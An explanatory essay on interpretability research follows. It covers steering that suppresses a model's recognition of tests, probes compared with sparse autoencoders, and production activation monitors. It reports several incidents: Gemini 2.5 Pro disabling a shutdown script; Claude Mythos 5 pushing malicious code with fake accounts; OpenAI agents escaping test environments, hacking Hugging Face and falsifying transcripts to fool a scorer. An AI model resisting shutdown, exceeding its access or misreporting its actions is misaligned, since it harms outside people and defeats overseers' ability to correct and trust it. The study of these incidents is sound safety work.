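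Anthropic tests its networks for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intend. Sonnet 4.5 showed none in these tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay that Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in December 2025, explains that this wasn't good news because Sonnet had become much better at recognising tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action when it recognised one.

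Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to suppress this recognition by steering. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes the method, which needs only two prompts. One tells the network that it is in a test, and the other that it is talking to a real user. The researchers then calculate

v = activations for the test prompt − activations for the real-user prompt

new activations = old activations − α × v

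where α sets the strength of the change. If the prompts gave activations of (3, 1) and (1, 1), v would be (2, 0). With α = 1, an activation of (2.5, 4) would then become (0.5, 4). After the subtraction, Sonnet's rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0 to roughly 8 per cent.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Sonnet showed no misaligned behaviour in the ordinary tests | Behaviour alone |
| Subtracting v raises the rate to about 8 per cent | An intervention on activations |
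| Sonnet's good results depended on recognising the tests | An inference from both results |
| Sonnet would misbehave in 8 per cent of similar real situations | Neither result establishes this |

The inference about recognition is plausible, but it needs a control. Steering may make a network behave worse for reasons unrelated to tests, and Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. If steering along random directions of the same size raised the rate as much, general disruption would be the better explanation. The 8 per cent figure also isn't a reliable estimate of real behaviour. Steering solved the problem only partially, so Sonnet may still have recognised some tests and behaved better in them, and side effects may have pushed the rate up.

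This did not require knowing how Sonnet recognises a test. The result shows that v affects something that influences Sonnet's behaviour, but a different pair of prompts might have produced another direction that worked equally well. Similarly, two separate groups of neurons could each change a network's answer about *The Lion King*.

### Why Google DeepMind changed its aims

Over the year before the essay, the DeepMind team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and adopted what it calls pragmatic interpretability. In this approach, researchers choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and measure their progress on a "proxy task", a test they can run on today's networks. In one task, researchers trained a network to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it.

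Some of the team's reasons concern feasibility. It was disappointed by how little progress anyone had made towards full reverse-engineering, and it lists several obstacles:

- networks can spread features over several layers;
- sparse autoencoders leave an error that shows no sign of going away;
- self-repair makes the results of interventions hard to read;
- AI agents take many turns and use tools, which makes the algorithm to be explained much more complicated;
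- methods for building networks that are easy to interpret still cost too much to use on the largest ones.

The team's other reasons concern urgency. It wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and particularly values work that would help if artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) arrived in two to five. Someone who mainly wanted to understand networks could accept all of this evidence and still choose differently. The team concedes in its essay that its way of choosing problems is probably less relevant to such a person, and that it "can't rule out" more ambitious goals succeeding, given time and investment. The change of aims is therefore good evidence that complete accounts take a lot of time and resources to produce, but much weaker evidence that they are impossible.

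The team also advises researchers to try the simplest method first. It did so when investigating why Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Gemini sometimes did this even when the prompt included "please let us shut you down". The researchers read Gemini's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they added that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied.

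This explains the behaviour in one sense, because it identifies a difference in the prompt that changes what Gemini does. It does not describe the algorithm the network uses to weigh one instruction against another, as a mechanistic explanation would. The researchers stopped there because they only wanted to know whether the behaviour was as sinister as it looked.

### Sparse autoencoders in practical tasks

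The DeepMind team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. At first it mainly tried to make the autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, and Nanda says this taught him little about whether they were useful. The team learned more from practical tasks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether autoencoder features help detect harmful intent in users' prompts that differ from the training examples. An ordinary linear probe did better than the features on these prompts, though the team had expected the opposite. The probe also needed little compute.

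Kantamneni and Engels (2025) got a similar result when they compared probes built on autoencoder features with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability. Averaged across datasets, the feature-based probes did worse in every kind of setting the researchers tried. Simple methods also did about as well as autoencoders at finding misleading patterns in data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong alternative.

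A probe likely has two advantages over an autoencoder here. It is trained on labelled examples of the concept researchers want to detect, while the autoencoder isn't trained to find any particular concept. The probe also has access to the whole activation, part of which the autoencoder loses. A probe's better performance therefore doesn't show that the autoencoder's features are unreal.

These comparisons also apply only when researchers already know what they are looking for. When they don't, Nanda considers autoencoders "actually pretty great" at suggesting hypotheses. For example, autoencoders have helped researchers discover a network's hidden goal and find features that indicate whether a network can recall facts about a subject. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026, Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson still called them a valuable tool and presented a new variety. For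 a theory of a network, suggesting hypotheses may be the more important use, provided researchers then test the hypotheses by intervening on the network.

### Replies from researchers who want fuller accounts

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. They might never have developed those theories if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years. The DeepMind team accepts that this might be true, and its members disagree about how much basic science to do. But the team thinks researchers already do more curiosity-driven work than its value justifies, because they enjoy it. The dispute is about how to divide research effort, and neither side offers evidence on whether a full account of a network can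 exist.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical essay from 2026, raises the more serious problem that researchers who keep only the methods that beat simple alternatives on practical tasks will keep them whether or not they produce understanding. The Sonnet case supports this worry, because the winning method revealed almost nothing about how Sonnet recognises a test. However, the DeepMind team also accepts a prediction drawn from a hypothesis about a mechanism as a proxy task. Under that standard, Wang and colleagues could have used their prediction that GPT-2 small would make more errors when both names occurred twice.

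Understanding a mechanism can have unplanned practical benefits. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives the example of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. Their discovery led to better designs for state space models, another type of network. This transfer between architectures is some evidence that the mechanism wasn't just a quirk of the networks first studied.

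Other researchers are still looking for a general way to describe a network's parts. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that single neurons are easier to interpret than most of the field believed. They removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the main MLP layers of a Qwen language model with about 35 billion weights each time the network ran, and its loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons, which a language model used to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

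These results make the neuron a more promising unit than the earlier discussion of superposition suggests. The network may still need more than a tenth of its neurons overall, because a neuron that is weak on one passage may be strong on the next. A small average rise in loss can also hide a large effect on a few tasks. A description of when each neuron is active is still a list of parts, and researchers would have to connect those parts to explain a behaviour.

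Tigges and colleagues work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in the result. At least one large AI company takes the approach seriously. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote the paper.

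### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. In December 2026 it announced that its focus had moved over the past year to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey (2026) gives several reasons in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

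One reason for AI companies to use interpretability is that reading what a network writes may become a less effective way to catch problems, because more of its processing never appears in words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude networks at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and companies need to find out why.

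Lindsey also says that a complete account of a network's mechanisms has proved difficult, so feasibility played a part at Anthropic too. But the other reasons would favour the same change even if a complete account were certain to arrive in ten years. The team has given up one route to a theory, at least for now, but it still seeks general explanations through basic research on how networks process information and generalise, at several levels of abstraction.

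Translating activations into text has proved easier, and Anthropic now runs monitors in production based on tools that do this. Such a monitor is useful if it warns more often when something is wrong. It doesn't need a complete theory of the network, and may describe only a small part of what the network is doing.

When the tool reports nothing, the result is much harder to interpret, because the tool may have missed the relevant part of the activation. The text it produces may also be partly invented, and *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced it. Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is similarly cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many of the techniques are new and that their effectiveness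 is poorly understood.

### Investigating what Claude Mythos 5 did

In July 2026, AISI discovered that AI agents had acted against real people during one of its cybersecurity tests. The agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off their safeguards against misuse. AISI (2026) reports that, in the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

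Behavioural evidence was enough to establish what happened and how often, so nobody had to examine activations. AISI ran the test 122 times with several networks and catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five.

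It is harder to tell what Mythos 5 took the situation to be. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August AISI was not yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test. Lindsey says such investigations often depend on what a network was "thinking" when it acted, and lists this one among those the interpretability team has worked on.

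To explain the attack by a pattern for "this is a simulation", researchers would have to find the pattern when Mythos 5 submitted the code and show that weakening it in a rerun made the attack less likely. Even if the effect were strong, other causes, such as the wording of the task, could also have contributed.

Some of the public explanations do more than describe what the agents did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published while the company's detailed analysis was still under way, blames poor operational security and two faults in the company's networks. One fault is a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, which is close to a summary of the behaviour. The other is "motivated reasoning", which is a claim about causes because it implies that the network reached a convenient conclusion because of its goal. A transcript can show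 that the conclusion was convenient, but to test whether the goal caused it, researchers need to change the goal and see whether the conclusion changes.

The same statement also covered separate incidents in which Claude networks broke into real systems. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but somebody had connected the network to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched transcripts for further cases. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed one incident. A wider scan covered 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million, about 2 per cent, for Claude to review. It found the four known incidents and no others as serious. A search of behaviour was therefore enough to find incidents, though only among the transcripts it covered.

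XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer networks behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The newer networks might have been trained better, or they might have recognised that they were in a test. Either would explain good behaviour in the test, so more results of that kind can't establish which explanation is right. Suppressing the recognition, as Lindsey's team did with Sonnet 4.5, could help to establish this.

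Investigators of another incident in July had no evidence from inside the networks. Agents at OpenAI had escaped from their test environments and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, according to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026). The agents had tried to falsify their transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them, and METR found small, successful falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Activations could have provided a separate check on what the agents wrote, but METR couldn't run the main network involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.
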